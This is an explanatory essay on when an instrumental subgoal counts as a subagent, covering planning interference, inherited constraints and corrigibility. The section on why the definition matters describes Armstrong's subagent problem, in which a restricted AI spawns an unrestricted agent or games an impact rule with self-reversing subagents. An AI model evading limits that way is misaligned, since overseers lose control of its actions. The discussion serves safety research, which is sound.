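# When an instrumental subgoal counts as a subagent

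## Subgoals, subagents and the question between them

Planners, whether people or machines, usually pursue a goal by working out what must be true first and then trying to make it true. These intermediate aims are subgoals. Artificial intelligence researchers sometimes call the part of a planner that works on a subgoal a *subagent*, meaning an agent inside or beneath a larger one. It is unclear when this description is literally correct, and people who use the term disagree about what qualifies as a subagent.

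Suppose someone sets out to bake a chocolate cake. She has milk, eggs and flour but no cocoa powder, so she goes out to buy some. This example comes from *Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing*, which John Wentworth and David Lorell posted in January 2025 on LessWrong, a forum for discussion of rationality and AI. The cake is the baker's *terminal goal*, a goal she pursues for its own sake. The cocoa is an *instrumental subgoal*, which she pursues only because reaching it helps with another goal. She cares about nothing except the cake, so she wouldn't mind if the oven melted ten minutes after the cake came out, but she would mind a great deal if it melted while she was out buying cocoa, because she would still need it to bake the cake.

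A *subprocess* is whatever part or phase of a planner works on a subgoal, which here is the thinking and walking that go into finding an open shop and the right shelf. Calling it a subprocess doesn't imply that it is an agent. The *parent process* is the one that set the subgoal and that the subprocess serves, in this case the baking. A subprocess can also be a parent process: if the baker needs her keys before she can leave the house, the cocoa errand is the parent process of the search for the keys. One commenter under Wentworth and Lorell's post pictured these relationships as a graph, with an arrow from each goal to any goal that it serves, so a terminal goal has no arrow leading out of it.

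When the baker splits "bake a cake" into getting cocoa, heating the oven and mixing the batter, she performs a *problem factorization*, dividing a problem into subproblems that she can solve mostly separately. The subproblems are seldom entirely separate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) describes a case by Ryan Millsap in which Kenny needs to bake both bread and cake for a display about Marie Antoinette. Baking a giant loaf is one way to bake the bread, but it uses up all the flour and leaves none for the cake. Each step looks like a good means to the step above it, but baking the giant loaf prevents Kenny from completing the display.

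### Where a subgoal gets its value

English blurs the line between terminal and instrumental, since a person can "want" cocoa and "want" cake in the same breath. *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, an older essay from the same forum, draws the line with a very small decision system. The system has a list of actions, a list of outcomes, a utility function that gives every outcome a number, and a table of the probability of each outcome given each action. It scores an action A by its expected utility,

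EU(A) = Σ U(O) × P(O | A), summed over all outcomes O,

and picks the action with the highest score. In the essay's example, a sister has pneumonia. Her survival has utility 1 and her death 0. With penicillin she survives with probability 0.9, without it with probability 0.3. The two expected utilities are therefore 0.9 and 0.3, and the system gives her the penicillin.

The terminal value in this example is in the utility function, which assigns utility only to the sister's life and none to penicillin. The system doesn't represent instrumental values, because each action leads directly to an outcome. They appear once a planner represents the chain of events from action to outcome. If some state B tends to lead to C, however the planner brings B about, the planner can save effort by looking first for a B that leads to C and then for an action that leads to B. Cocoa in the kitchen is one such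 B. Valuing it is a shortcut in the calculation that can fail. For example, tearing off a car door with a steam shovel is a way to get in, but someone who needs to drive the car to the shop wouldn't do it.

Instrumental value also changes as soon as the planner's beliefs do. The essay describes someone who wants chocolate and has already pocketed the car keys when the radio reports that an earthquake has destroyed all the chocolate at the local supermarket. The person takes the keys back out and has a chocolate pizza delivered instead. The terminal goal is the same, but the drive, the car and the keys were valuable only as steps toward chocolate, and they no longer lead to it.

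On this view, a subgoal is very different from an agent, because it is an intermediate step in the planner's calculation and the planner can drop it at any time.

### The question and the reply

Wentworth and Lorell were themselves interested in *corrigibility*, an agent's willingness to let the process it serves correct, redirect or stop it, without resisting or manipulating that process. If the baker decides halfway to the shop that she would prefer a lemon cake, and her cocoa errand is corrigible, she gives it up. They argue that instrumental goals automatically come with something like corrigibility, because a person who pursues cocoa for a cake has good reason not to spoil the rest of the baking.

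Near the end of the discussion, a commenter reused the metaphor of goals stepping on each other's toes. If instrumental goals already try not to do this, the commenter asked, "what else would they need to deserve the name of 'subagents'?"

The person who replied distinguished an instrumental goal from the subagent that pursues it, which the question had conflated, and did not list any requirements. On this view, corrigibility is a property of the goal, so researchers can learn about it by studying goals, which is to say problem factorization, without looking at subagents.

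The cocoa example shows why the separation is useful. One can write the goal as a constrained optimization problem of obtaining cocoa without breaking the eggs, wrecking the oven or spending the money for the butter. This description leaves open who goes to the shop. The baker might go herself, send her brother or order from a delivery firm. The goal is the same in all three cases, but what pursues it differs in nearly every respect relevant to agency.

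Another commenter, who had first read the post as a claim about agents, said they didn't really know what a "corrigible goal" would be. Hudson (2025) has since defined one in *Corrigibility Transformation* as a goal that does not give an incentive to take actions that avoid proper updates to the goal or avoid shutdown. Hudson has in mind AI systems in training, but the definition fits the errand well enough. The goal "have cocoa, whatever happens" gives the shopper a reason not to answer the phone, in case the plan has changed, while "have cocoa if the cake still needs it" gives no such reason.

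So the reply seems right about at least a good part of corrigibility, but it does not settle the first commenter's question. It refers to "the subagent which pursues that instrumental goal", which assumes without argument that the pursuer is a subagent. Something has to pursue a goal such as buying cocoa, but the description of the goal leaves out the facts about the pursuer that determine whether it is an agent.

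### Helpers, constituents and committees

Some of the confusion comes from the word "subagent", which people use for a helper that an agent creates or engages, a constituent of a group or a mind, and a member of an imagined committee that stands for someone's preferences. A claim that is true of helpers can easily be false of constituents.

In law, an agent acts on behalf of someone else, the principal, and a subagent is someone the agent appoints to help. The law generally doesn't let agents appoint subagents, with narrow exceptions. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) applies this concept to AI systems and asks when they should have authority to appoint subagents, including humans, such as crowdworkers hired for a task the system can't do itself.

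Software engineers also use "subagent" to mean a helper, though they do not all build the same thing under that name. *SemaClaw* (2026), a design for personal AI assistants, gives every subagent its own persona, instructions and workflow, and describes it as an agent in its own right, not just an executor of subtasks. The "sub-agents" of *EffGen* (2026), a framework for small language models, are simpler. The program records some settings for each subtask, including the parent's model, and runs the subtask from that record without constructing a fully independent agent.

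A constituent, unlike a helper, need not have been created for a purpose. *Subagents, akrasia, and coherence in humans* describes the human mind as a collection of such parts (akrasia is acting against one's own better judgment). A default planning subagent works out what to do, and "protectors" block actions that would lead to situations they treat as unacceptable. The planner has no direct access to the protectors' goals, and any protector can overrule it, whereas a helper answers to the process that created it. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of the difficulties in formalizing good reasoning for agents that are part of the world they act on, notes more generally that such an agent consists of parts, which can work at cross purposes.

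In *Why Subagents?*, Wentworth represented a set of preferences as a committee that must approve every change unanimously, with one member for each dimension of preference. He retracted a central claim of the argument four years later in *Why Not Subagents?*. The committee is a way to describe preferences, so its members need not correspond to separate mechanisms.

A baker could have all of these. If she sends her brother to the shop, he is a helper. Her craving for chocolate and her dislike of going out in the rain are constituents, if they are agents at all, and she didn't create them. If an observer describes her choice between two brands as a vote between flavor and thrift, the observer has made up the voters.

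When she buys the cocoa herself, the subprocess that does the buying is harder to classify. It exists because the plan required it, like the brother's errand, but it is part of her, like the craving. The commenter asks about cases like this one, in which a larger agent assigns a subgoal to one of its own parts. Calling that part a subagent means claiming that it is itself an agent.

### Why the definition matters

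The distinction matters in practice because some people want to make rules about subagents. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, explained why in describing what he called the *subagent problem*. Suppose that the makers of a powerful AI system try to keep it harmless by limiting the resources it may use or confining it to a certain space. For many of the goals that the system could have, one good solution is to create a second powerful agent with the same goal, which can ignore the restrictions on the first and takes over everything in reach. Armstrong regarded this as in a sense the ultimate case of *instrumental convergence*, the tendency for the same means to be useful for many different goals.

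A rule against subagents has to define them, and if the definition is imperfect, the system has a reason to build something that does the work of a subagent but falls just outside the wording. Armstrong tried a rule that avoids the word and looks only at effects. It requires that if the AI system were to stop, its influence on the world would largely stop too, so that no other agent could continue pursuing its goal. A system under this rule would have a motive to create powerful subagents that would carefully reverse their earlier influence if the system were destroyed, because it could then have subagents and still satisfy the rule.

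Suppose a baker has promised not to send anyone to the shop, then leaves a standing order with the grocer. Whether she has kept her promise depends on whether a standing order counts as sending someone.

Armstrong, who called his notes preliminary, sorted the possible defenses by whether they would prevent the existence of subagents, their creation, their influence, or their independence from the original agent. For example, a system that can choose only from a fixed set of outputs may be unable to create a subagent. He thought influence and independence were especially tricky to control. A formal measure of influence has to match what people informally mean by it. The plan for independence was to keep subagents aligned with the original agent and give that agent a goal of "dying" that would include ending all its subagents, but nobody had yet defined such a goal well. In 2020 he returned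 to the subject in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, which covers how subagents can undermine penalties meant to limit an AI system's impact on the world.

The boundary also matters for corrigibility. *Simplifying Corrigibility* disagrees with a 2015 paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, and argues that a corrigible agent does not have to ensure that its subagents and successors are corrigible. It argues that the agent's makers can do this better by modifying the agent's end goals directly. Anyone who prefers to keep the requirement needs to know whether it covers every subprocess that the agent starts or only those that are agents themselves.

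### Candidate criteria

A subprocess might need any or all of the following before it counts as a subagent:

- It pursues its subgoal without making the planner's other subgoals much harder to reach, a property known below as *non-interference*.
- It adapts to consequences, so that it would act differently if its actions had different effects.
- It has choices of its own, with more than one course of action open to it.
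- It answers to its parent process, which can correct, redirect or stop it.
- It holds on to its goal when obstacles or distractions come up.

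## How subgoals interfere within a single plan

The commenter's question began with goals that try not to interfere with each other, so non-interference is a natural criterion to try first. Researchers in automated planning, the branch of AI that builds programs to work out sequences of actions, have studied how subgoals interfere since the 1970s. They define interference using only a list of steps and a record of what each step requires and changes, without mentioning agents.

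### Preconditions, effects and threats

Classical planning represents the world as a set of facts, such as "there is cocoa in the kitchen". Every action has *preconditions*, which are facts that must be true before it can happen, and *effects*, which are facts that it makes true or false. A planner receives the starting facts, the goal facts and the available actions, and searches for a sequence of actions that makes the goal facts true. Basic classical planning assumes that each action has only one possible result, that the planner has a complete description of the starting situation, and that only the planned actions change the world.

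Four actions are enough for the baker:

| Action | Preconditions | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| Go to the shop | Money | Cocoa in the kitchen; oven not hot |
| Heat the oven | None | Oven hot |
| Mix the batter | Cocoa, eggs, flour, milk | Batter ready |
| Bake | Batter ready, oven hot | Cake |

The trip to the shop leaves the oven cold because she won't leave it on in an empty house.

A planner can work backward from the cake. Baking requires a hot oven, so the planner adds "heat the oven" and records the reason for adding it. This record, called a *causal link*, consists of the step that supplies a fact, the step that needs it, and the fact itself. Baking also requires batter, which requires cocoa, which requires the trip to the shop, and the planner records those links too. The shop trip must come before the mixing, and the mixing before the baking, but the planner hasn't yet decided whether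 to heat the oven before or after the trip.

A step can interfere with a plan by *threatening* a causal link. It does so if it would undo the linked fact and the plan allows it to happen between the step that supplies the fact and the step that needs it. The shop trip threatens the link between heating and baking. If the baker heats the oven and then goes out for cocoa, the oven will be cold when she returns.

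The planner can repair the plan by moving the threatening step before the step that supplies the fact. Planning researchers call this *demotion*. Here it means going to the shop before heating the oven. *Promotion* instead moves the threatening step after the step that uses the fact. That would mean going to the shop after baking, which is impossible because the batter needs the cocoa. Dyer's *CS 540 Lecture Notes*, written for a University of Wisconsin course, give a procedure that goes through every threatened link, tries one of these two reorderings, and reports failure if the resulting order is contradictory.

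After a failure, the planner can go back and choose another step. For example, the baker could have the cocoa delivered without leaving the oven. Sometimes reordering the steps doesn't help. Kenny, who needed bread and cake for his Marie Antoinette display, can't fix his plan by baking the cake first, because the giant loaf needs all the flour, so he has to bake a smaller loaf.

All of this is bookkeeping that the planner can do one check at a time, since a plan with *n* steps has on the order of *n*² links and *n*³ possible threats. The planner does all the checking and moves the shop trip, which is only an entry in the plan with some preconditions and effects.

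### The Sussman anomaly

The best-known example of interference is named after Gerald Sussman, a computer scientist who worked on early planning programs. It takes place in the *blocks world*, in which a robot stacks blocks on a table. The robot can move only one block at a time, and only if nothing is on top of that block. At the start, blocks A and B are on the table, and block C is on A. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C.

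This goal divides into two subgoals, "A on B" and "B on C". If the planner starts with "A on B", it moves C to the table and puts A on B. It can't then move B onto C with A on top, so it takes A off, which undoes the first subgoal. It then puts B on C and puts A back on B, making five moves in total.

Starting with "B on C" is worse, taking seven moves in total. The planner reaches this subgoal in one move, but C is still on A, so A is now at the bottom of a stack of three. To free A, the planner has to take B off C, which undoes the finished subgoal, and then move C to the table. It then puts A on B, but B is no longer on C, so it has to take A off, put B on C, and put A back.

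The shortest plan has three moves: C to the table, B onto C, and A onto B. The first move works toward "A on B" by freeing A, the second completes "B on C", and the third completes "A on B". The planner has to start one subgoal, complete the other, and then return to the first. The University of Illinois uses the puzzle in its lecture notes to show why strictly hierarchical planning, in which a planner deals with one subgoal and then the next, doesn't always work.

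A planner that records causal links can find this order by repairing threats. Moving B onto C requires that nothing be on top of B, which is true at the start. Moving A onto B would make it false, so that move threatens the link. The planner can't place the move before the start, so it places it after B is moved onto C. Similarly, moving B onto C would cover C, which must be clear to be moved to the table, so the planner delays that move until C is on the table. These two delays, called promotions, put all three moves in the right order.

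Early programs handled such cases less directly. Tate (1975) pointed out that STRIPS and HACKER could retry a goal after an interaction had undone it, but that STRIPS often produced unnecessarily long solutions when it did. Tate instead considered every way of interleaving the goals and their subgoals, and tracked the period during which each goal had to hold once achieved. A causal link protects a fact in much the same way.

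The two subgoals in the Sussman anomaly are compatible, since the finished tower satisfies both, and neither is harmful on its own. They conflict because of the order in which the planner carries out the steps, so a planner can't find the conflict by examining one subgoal at a time.

### What interference does to the cost of search

In 1987 the computer scientist Richard Korf classified sets of subgoals by how much they interfere. They are *independent* if every action affects progress toward only one of them. They are *serializable* if the planner can always solve them in some fixed order without undoing any already solved. If no such order exists, they are *non-serializable*. Solving a Rubik's cube one piece at a time is an example of this last kind, because the solver repeatedly has to disturb finished pieces to place the next one.

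A planner can search far fewer sequences when its subgoals are independent. Suppose it has three subgoals, each four moves away, and six possible moves at every point. If it searches for a single twelve-move solution, it may have to consider 6¹² sequences, or about 2.2 billion. If the subgoals are independent and two of the six moves affect each, it can search for each solution separately and consider 3 × 2⁴ = 48 sequences.

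Serializable subgoals fall in between. The planner may have to consider all six moves at each step, but it never has to search for more than one subgoal at a time. If each subgoal still takes only four moves after the planner has reached the earlier ones, it considers at most 3 × 6⁴ = 3,888 sequences. A subgoal may take more than four moves, though, because the planner has to preserve the subgoals it has already reached, and it may first have to find the right order. Non-serializable subgoals can still save some work, but the planner has to look far enough ahead to undo a finished subgoal, make progress and restore it. In the worst case, it has to search for all the subgoals together and saves no work by dividing the problem.

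Whether subgoals are serializable also depends on the planner. A slide from Arizona State University's *Subgoal Interactions and Planner Selection* defines two subgoals as *trivially serializable*, relative to a class of partial plans, if the planner can extend every plan in that class for the first subgoal into a plan for both. A planner that can only add moves to the end of a plan can't extend the one-move plan "B onto C" this way without undoing the first subgoal. A planner that can insert moves anywhere can add "C to the table" before that move and "A onto B" after it, which produces the three-move solution.

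The second planner avoids trouble because it commits to less, fixing a move but not what comes before it. This flexibility means each partial plan takes more computation to handle, so the compromise recommended in the slide is to choose the planner that commits to as much as possible while keeping most problems trivially serializable.

Much of the difficulty in standard planning problems seems to come from having several goals at once. In *Width and Serialization of Classical Planning Problems*, Lipovetzky and Geffner introduced a measure of problem difficulty called width and a simple search procedure whose running time is exponential in the width. They showed that many benchmark domains have a small width when the goal is a single fact, which makes these problems fairly quick to solve. Benchmark goals usually include several facts, so they used the same procedure to order the facts and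 then solve the resulting subproblems.

Subgoals can also interfere without undoing each other's work. In *On the complexity of blocks-world planning*, Gupta and Nau (1992) proved that finding the shortest plan in the best-known version of the blocks world is NP-hard, so there is probably no efficient method that works in every case. They traced the difficulty to what they called *deadlocks*, rather than to conflicts like the Sussman anomaly, which researchers often use the blocks world to illustrate. Without deadlocks, a simple strategy easily finds a shortest plan, even if some steps would undo conditions that others need.

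In a small deadlock, block A is on C and block B is on D, and the goal is to have A on D and B on C. Neither A nor B can move to its goal position until the other has moved, so the planner has to put one of them on the table temporarily. With only two blocks it doesn't matter which, but in a large problem with many overlapping deadlocks it is hard to choose the blocks that keep the plan short. The blocks obstruct each other here, but no step undoes what another has achieved.

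### Programs that pursue several goals at once

The planners described so far work out a complete plan before acting. Many programs instead have several active goals at once and choose the details as they go. A delivery robot might be carrying a parcel, keeping its battery charged and responding to a new request. AI researchers call the whole program an agent, not each of its goals.

These programs' goals can easily interfere with one another. Winikoff observed in *An Integrated Formal Framework for Reasoning about Goal Interactions* that most platforms for building such programs offered no support for detecting interactions between goals, so a program could pursue conflicting goals at the same time. Yao and Logan described in *Action-Level Intention Selection for BDI Agents* how interference arises when a program interleaves several plans, since a step in one plan can make a step in another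 impossible.

In 2003, John Thangarajah, Lin Padgham and Michael Winikoff proposed a way for a program to detect this kind of interference before it happens. The program stores its options as a tree, in which each goal has one or more plans that could achieve it, and each plan may have subgoals with their own plans. Working up from the bottom of the tree, the program summarizes what pursuing each goal requires and what effects it can have. It separates definite effects, which occur whichever way the program pursues the goal, from possible effects, which occur under only some of the plans.

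Suppose the baker's program has three plans for getting cocoa: walking to the shop, driving there and having it delivered. All three cost money, so spending money is a definite effect of the goal. Only the first two leave the oven cold, so a cold oven is a possible effect. If the program has already heated the oven for another dish, it can check this summary of effects against its need to keep the oven hot. Because a cold oven is only a possible effect, the program can choose delivery instead of postponing the cocoa. If every plan left the oven cold, it would have to wait until the other dish was done.

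The program protects a fact this way for as long as a later step depends on it, and schedules its goals and steps accordingly. This is the causal link again, except that the program applies it to goals whose steps it hasn't chosen yet.

*Theoretical and Experimental Results on the Goal-Plan Tree Problem* (Shaw, Farwer and Bordini, 2008) presents experimental results for different types of reasoning about goals in combination. According to the paper, Thangarajah and colleagues had published results for each type by itself, but nobody had published results for the types combined. A real program needs the combination because it has to avoid conflicts, share scarce resources and detect when one action serves two goals, all at the same time. Thangarajah continued the work with Padgham in *Computationally Effective Reasoning About Goal Interactions* (2011).

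The method may not scale, because the summaries can grow exponentially with the number of goals and plans a program has taken on. Shaw and Bordini had earlier proposed translating the tree into a Petri net, a diagram in which tokens move from place to place as events occur, instead of using summaries. Yao and Logan objected that earlier approaches treated each plan as an indivisible unit, so they scheduled individual actions instead.

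These disagreements are about how to do the checking and in how much detail. In each case, the program as a whole compares its goals and decides what to do next. The goal of getting cocoa has a summary attached, but it doesn't evaluate the options itself.

### From one planner to two agents

The philosopher Michael Bratman's account of human intention has strongly influenced how researchers design these programs. In his view, an intention is more than a strong desire, because it also limits what a person goes on to consider. Bratman (2022), in *A Planning Theory of Acting Together*, gives the example of a plan to visit his sister in Boston next month. The plan gives him the problem of how to get there and rules out some options, such as buying a ticket to Paris instead.

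Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988), in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, turned this account into a design for a program. One part of the program proposes ways to carry out existing plans, and another looks for new opportunities. A *compatibility filter* then removes options that are inconsistent with the program's existing plans, and the program weighs only those that remain. The filter is meant to save time, since deliberation is slow and the world may change in the meantime.

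The filter therefore has to use little computation, even if this makes it less accurate. For instance, it might check only whether two activities overlap in time and place. Bratman and colleagues accepted that it might be "leaky" and let through some options that conflict, or "clogged" and block some that don't. They also added an override so that an incompatible option can still be considered if it is important enough. An override that is too sensitive will make the program constantly reconsider its plans, while one that isn't sensitive enough will make it miss important options.

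Bratman and colleagues also explain why it helps to leave plans incomplete. Someone who plans to spend all her cash on lunch can't also plan to buy a book with cash, but she can still plan to buy the book, because she might pay by credit card. The less she has decided about how to buy the book, the fewer other plans the purchase can conflict with. The planner that could insert a step before "B onto C" had the same advantage.

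So far, a single planner has been keeping its own plans consistent. Now suppose the baker and her brother are making dinner together. She plans to heat the oven at five, and he plans to clean it at the same time. Each person's own plans are consistent, so if they check only those, neither will find the conflict, and no third party can read both sets of plans and reschedule a step.

Bratman answers by giving each person's intention more content. When two people share an intention to travel to Boston together, each intends that both of them travel there, and that they do so partly because of the other's intention. This excludes cases where each plans to throw the other into the trunk of the car. Each also intends that their subplans *mesh*, meaning roughly that they could carry out all of them together, and that the two of them respond to each other along the way. Other things being equal,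 each person's intention persists only if the other's does, and all of this is largely common knowledge between them.

Once the intention has this content, the ordinary demand for consistency applies to it. If the brother intends that the two of them make dinner through subplans that mesh, then cleaning the oven at five conflicts with his own intention as soon as he knows his sister's plan. He doesn't need a special rule about getting along with her. He also has a reason to help her, just as Bratman's traveler has a reason to help the other with the luggage.

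Cooperation requires more than staying out of each other's way. Bratman borrows an example from the philosopher Margaret Gilbert, in which strangers on a crowded sidewalk avoid collisions by constantly adjusting to each other. They are certainly agents, and they don't interfere with each other, but they aren't walking together. *A Reading of Michael E. Bratman's Shared Cooperative Activity* (Hoffman, 2003) lists three features that Bratman required of cooperation in earlier work: responsiveness to each other, commitment to the joint activity, and commitment to supporting each other. The strangers on the sidewalk have at most responsiveness.

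People acting together can make the same movements as people acting separately. In an example from the philosopher John Searle, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency*, people run to a shelter either because each wants to get there or because they are performing a piece together that calls for it. Searle concluded that the difference lies in their intentions, though the entry cautions that this conclusion may be premature. A note in the encyclopedia adds that Bratman's condition requires each person to intend that their subplans mesh, but doesn't explicitly require that the subplans actually mesh, and people might try and fail.

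Bratman offers his conditions as sufficient for acting together and leaves open whether they are necessary, so one can't use them to prove that two agents are *not* cooperating. But they show what changes when two people share the planning. The baker's planner can look up the effects of every step and put the steps in any order, so the shopping subgoal needs no information about the oven and no goal of its own concerning the cake. The baker can't rearrange her brother's plans this way, so he has to do some of the coordinating himself, which requires intentions of his own.

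### Non-interference is not sufficient

Non-interference is not enough to make something a subagent. In the three-move plan, "move C to the table" doesn't undo anything that another step needs, and it makes room for one of them. But it is a single instruction that can't detect whether it is in the way and has no other way of clearing block A. The planner made sure that it doesn't interfere, and could do the same for thousands of such steps.

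The commenter may instead have meant that a subprocess should count only if it keeps *itself* from interfering with other subgoals. The baker's brother does this if he is about to leave for the shop, notices that the oven is on and nobody else is home, and orders the cocoa instead. A central planner that chose delivery in advance would also have gotten cocoa to the kitchen with the oven still hot. But the brother noticed a problem that wasn't on anyone's list and had another option available. He therefore meets two of the other criteria, adapting to consequences and having choices of his own, which would count in his favor even if there were no other subgoals to interfere with.

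Non-interference can still be *evidence* of agency. Classical planners assume that nothing unexpected will happen, and the summaries used by programs with many goals can become unmanageably large. In a kitchen where the shop closes early and someone keeps moving the eggs, a central planner can't arrange everything beforehand. If a subprocess still avoids interfering with the others there, it probably does some of the checking and adjusting itself. We learn almost nothing about a subprocess from the same behavior in the blocks world, because the planner could have arranged it all in advance.

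Interfering with a plan doesn't stop something from being an agent, either. If the brother spends the cocoa money on comics, he ruins the cake, but he is still an agent.

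## The constraints a subgoal inherits from the goal it serves

Wentworth and Lorell argue in *Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing* that a goal pursued only for the sake of another goal already contains limits on how to pursue it. Such a limit is an *inherited constraint*. It comes from the goal that the subgoal serves, so nobody has to add it as a separate rule. A planner can also keep its subgoals from interfering by checking each step against the others, but that method doesn't depend on what the subgoals are like.

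### From a home kitchen to a restaurant

A baker getting cocoa for a cake has to protect her oven only because the cake still needs it. "Get cocoa" is therefore shorthand for getting cocoa without spoiling anything else the cake needs.

Wentworth and Lorell then make the cake an instrumental goal too. A chef in a big restaurant cares only about the restaurant's long-term success, and a customer orders a chocolate cake. This chef can't let the oven melt after the cake is done, because other customers will want other dishes. He doesn't know what they will order, so he can't work out exactly which tools and ingredients to spare and has to avoid waste and damage in general.

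The restaurant has other chefs, whom Wentworth and Lorell call subagents working on different instrumental subgoals. If the first chef uses some of the eggs, he has to put the rest where the others will look, or tell them where he left them. Otherwise someone wastes time searching, even though the eggs are intact. The constraints on how he makes his cake therefore also include being predictable and sharing information.

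All the chefs need clean plates, empty counter space and money. AI safety researchers usually treat shared needs like these as a source of danger. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, by Benson-Tilsen and Soares, summarizes Steve Omohundro's argument that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would by default have incentives to acquire computing power and amass resources, which could have quite harmful side effects even if the systems' goals were harmless. A chef whose terminal goal was this one cake would likewise grab the plates. A chef who bakes the cake for the restaurant's sake knows the others need plates too, so he leaves plenty for them. He will even wipe down a counter if he is better placed than his colleagues to do it. Wentworth and Lorell stress that this takes no "special sauce", since it follows from the cake being instrumental.

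So far the chef has a reason to respect only the people who serve the same goal, and he might be willing to wrong a taxi driver in another city. The last step is meant to extend the constraints to everyone. Suppose that plates, counter space and money are the only things useful for most purposes in the restaurant. Then a chef who avoids interfering with those will avoid interfering with most of what anyone there is doing, whatever they ultimately want. Wentworth and Lorell call this a generally corrigible strategy.

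This step is weaker than the others. It describes a policy that would be good for strangers, but the chef left plates to his colleagues because their work helps the restaurant, and a stranger's work may not.

### The cocoa errand as a constrained problem

The post contains no mathematics. The formula below is only an illustration and doesn't come from Wentworth and Lorell.

Let s be the present situation and s(a) the situation after the baker carries out a plan a. Let Dⱼ(s) be the difficulty of subgoal j in situation s, meaning the fewest minutes it would take to reach j from there, or infinity if it has become impossible. The constrained version of subgoal i is then:

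choose the plan a that reaches i in the fewest minutes, subject to Dⱼ(s(a)) − Dⱼ(s) ≤ εⱼ for every other subgoal j.

The number εⱼ is a tolerance, the most that the plan may add to the difficulty of subgoal j.

Suppose the baker has $12, an oven that takes 10 minutes to heat, and enough eggs on the counter. She also needs butter, which she can buy from a neighbor for $5 in 5 minutes. She does one thing at a time, so everything except the cocoa will take her 15 minutes. She can get the cocoa in five ways:

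| Plan | Minutes to get cocoa | Effect on the other subgoals | Minutes for everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tear the oven off its gas pipe to reach a tin behind it | 5 | Hot oven becomes impossible | Never done |
| Take the bus to the shop ($8 with the fare) | 8 | Butter takes 7 minutes more, because she has to hunt for a missing dollar | 30 |
| Order express delivery ($9) | 10 | Butter takes 25 minutes more, because she has to go to the bank | 50 |
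| Run to the shop, knocking over the eggs ($4) | 14 | Eggs take 15 minutes more, because she has to borrow some | 44 |
| Walk to the shop ($4) | 20 | None | 35 |

If getting cocoa were her terminal goal, she would choose the quickest plan, which is to tear out the oven. If she rules out any plan that makes another subgoal more than 5 minutes harder, walking is the only plan left.

But taking the bus is a better plan than walking, because it finishes everything 5 minutes sooner even though it makes the butter 7 minutes harder to get. With a tolerance of 7 minutes for the butter, the formula would have selected the bus. The baker can't find the right tolerance by thinking about cocoa or butter separately, because it depends on how much time the bus saves for the cake as a whole. The limits on a subgoal stand in for the parent goal, and if she sets them badly, they will exclude plans that serve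 the parent goal better.

Measuring difficulty in the restaurant requires two changes. The chef doesn't know which dishes customers will order, so he has to weight each possible subgoal by its probability. If there is a 20 percent chance that someone will order a lemon tart tomorrow, and using up the lemons tonight would add 30 minutes to making one, the expected delay is 6 minutes. He also has to measure each dish's difficulty for the chef who will cook it, given what that chef knows. Moving the eggs to another shelf adds no time for the person who moved them, but a colleague might spend 5 minutes searching for them, and a note on the refrigerator would reduce that to almost nothing. When difficulty is measured this way, the need to share information follows from the limit on difficulty.

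The formula gives the chef no reason to wipe down a counter, though. If he makes nobody's work harder, he satisfies every limit, however dirty the counter is. He wipes it because he wants the restaurant to succeed. So of the two parts of Wentworth and Lorell's claim about plates and counters, only the part about leaving things available is a constraint.

A commenter under the post explained the cake example differently. A higher goal tends to generate several subgoals at once, and none of them is important enough to override the others. On this view, competition restrains instrumental goals, which aren't safe in themselves. The formula partly supports this view, because a subgoal without competitors has no limits. For example, once the batter is in the oven and the baker only has to wait, she can drop every remaining egg on the floor without affecting the cake.

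### A claim about subgoals

One critic in the discussion predicted that an agent built on these principles would be fairly easy to make and would convert the universe into batteries, computers and robots. The critic didn't see why such an agent would respect agents with other terminal goals.

Wentworth replied that this misunderstood the idea, mainly because it was about subagents and the post was about subgoals. He pictured the terminal goal as one optimization problem and each instrumental goal as another, with constraints that keep its solution from interfering with the other subgoals. He hoped that many instrumental goals, serving many different terminal goals, would have roughly the same constraints. If they did, one could forget the terminal goal and expect an agent that respected the constraints to get along with others. It might still build batteries on a huge scale, but only in a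 way that didn't interfere with other plans and left the batteries easy for others to use. He called this a hand-wavy mental picture that he couldn't yet formalize.

Because the constraints are part of the problem, a subprocess can obey them without being an agent. The baker could cross out every plan in the table except walking, then give that plan to a robot that can only follow a fixed route to the shop. The robot would satisfy every constraint without containing a description of any of them.

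One reply in the discussion nevertheless described the central idea "in the subagents frame", as acting as though other subagents nearby were also working toward your terminal goal, so that you want to avoid messing them up. A baker alone in her kitchen can follow this advice by leaving the eggs where she will find them later, as if a colleague were going to mix the batter. The advice can therefore be useful even if there are no subagents.

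### What the chefs have in common

The critic who predicted the batteries agreed that a subprocess will be under pressure to be corrigible to the extent that it resembles an agent. Pursuing money is fine until it damages the ends the money was for, so the process pursuing those ends must be able to stop or change its subprocesses, preferably without constant supervision. But the critic thought the restaurant example showed less than it seemed to, because the chefs are all working toward the same end and the points about predictability apply only among them. Two agents who know they share an end will naturally want to coordinate, and explaining this doesn't require the notion of an instrumental goal.

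This seems right about predictability, but it doesn't explain why the baker's errand is constrained in the cake example, where she is alone and has nobody to coordinate with. The shared end explains why the constraints cover the other chefs but not the taxi driver.

We don't know whether an AI system shares our ends. The critic compared a subprocess to a limb. No agent would want to build itself a limb that resisted it, so we should expect agents' limbs to be corrigible, but the critic didn't think this was very important to know. The important question is whether people can build an AI system that is like a limb, or expect systems to develop that way, even as the system becomes vastly more powerful than the process supervising it.

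The critic also wished that the example had included a restaurant owner who steers the chefs based on a view of the whole business. Wentworth and Lorell's chef doesn't need steering, because the restaurant's success is his own terminal goal and he can work out the limits on his cake from that. A shopping subprocess might contain only the instruction to get cocoa for less than $7. It can't derive that limit or update it when the price of butter changes, so its parent process has to do both. The restaurant example therefore shows how inherited constraints work for chefs who are already full agents with the parent's goal, but it doesn't show that a narrower subprocess would discover those constraints for itself.

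Another objection uses the restaurant to question whether subprocesses have to be corrigible. A head chef sometimes closes a restaurant for renovation, to add seats or replace equipment. While the other staff are on furlough, they can't pursue their goals of cooking good food and earning a living. The commenter argued that progress toward a terminal goal isn't always steady, so what helps or hinders it locally may not predict what happens in the long run.

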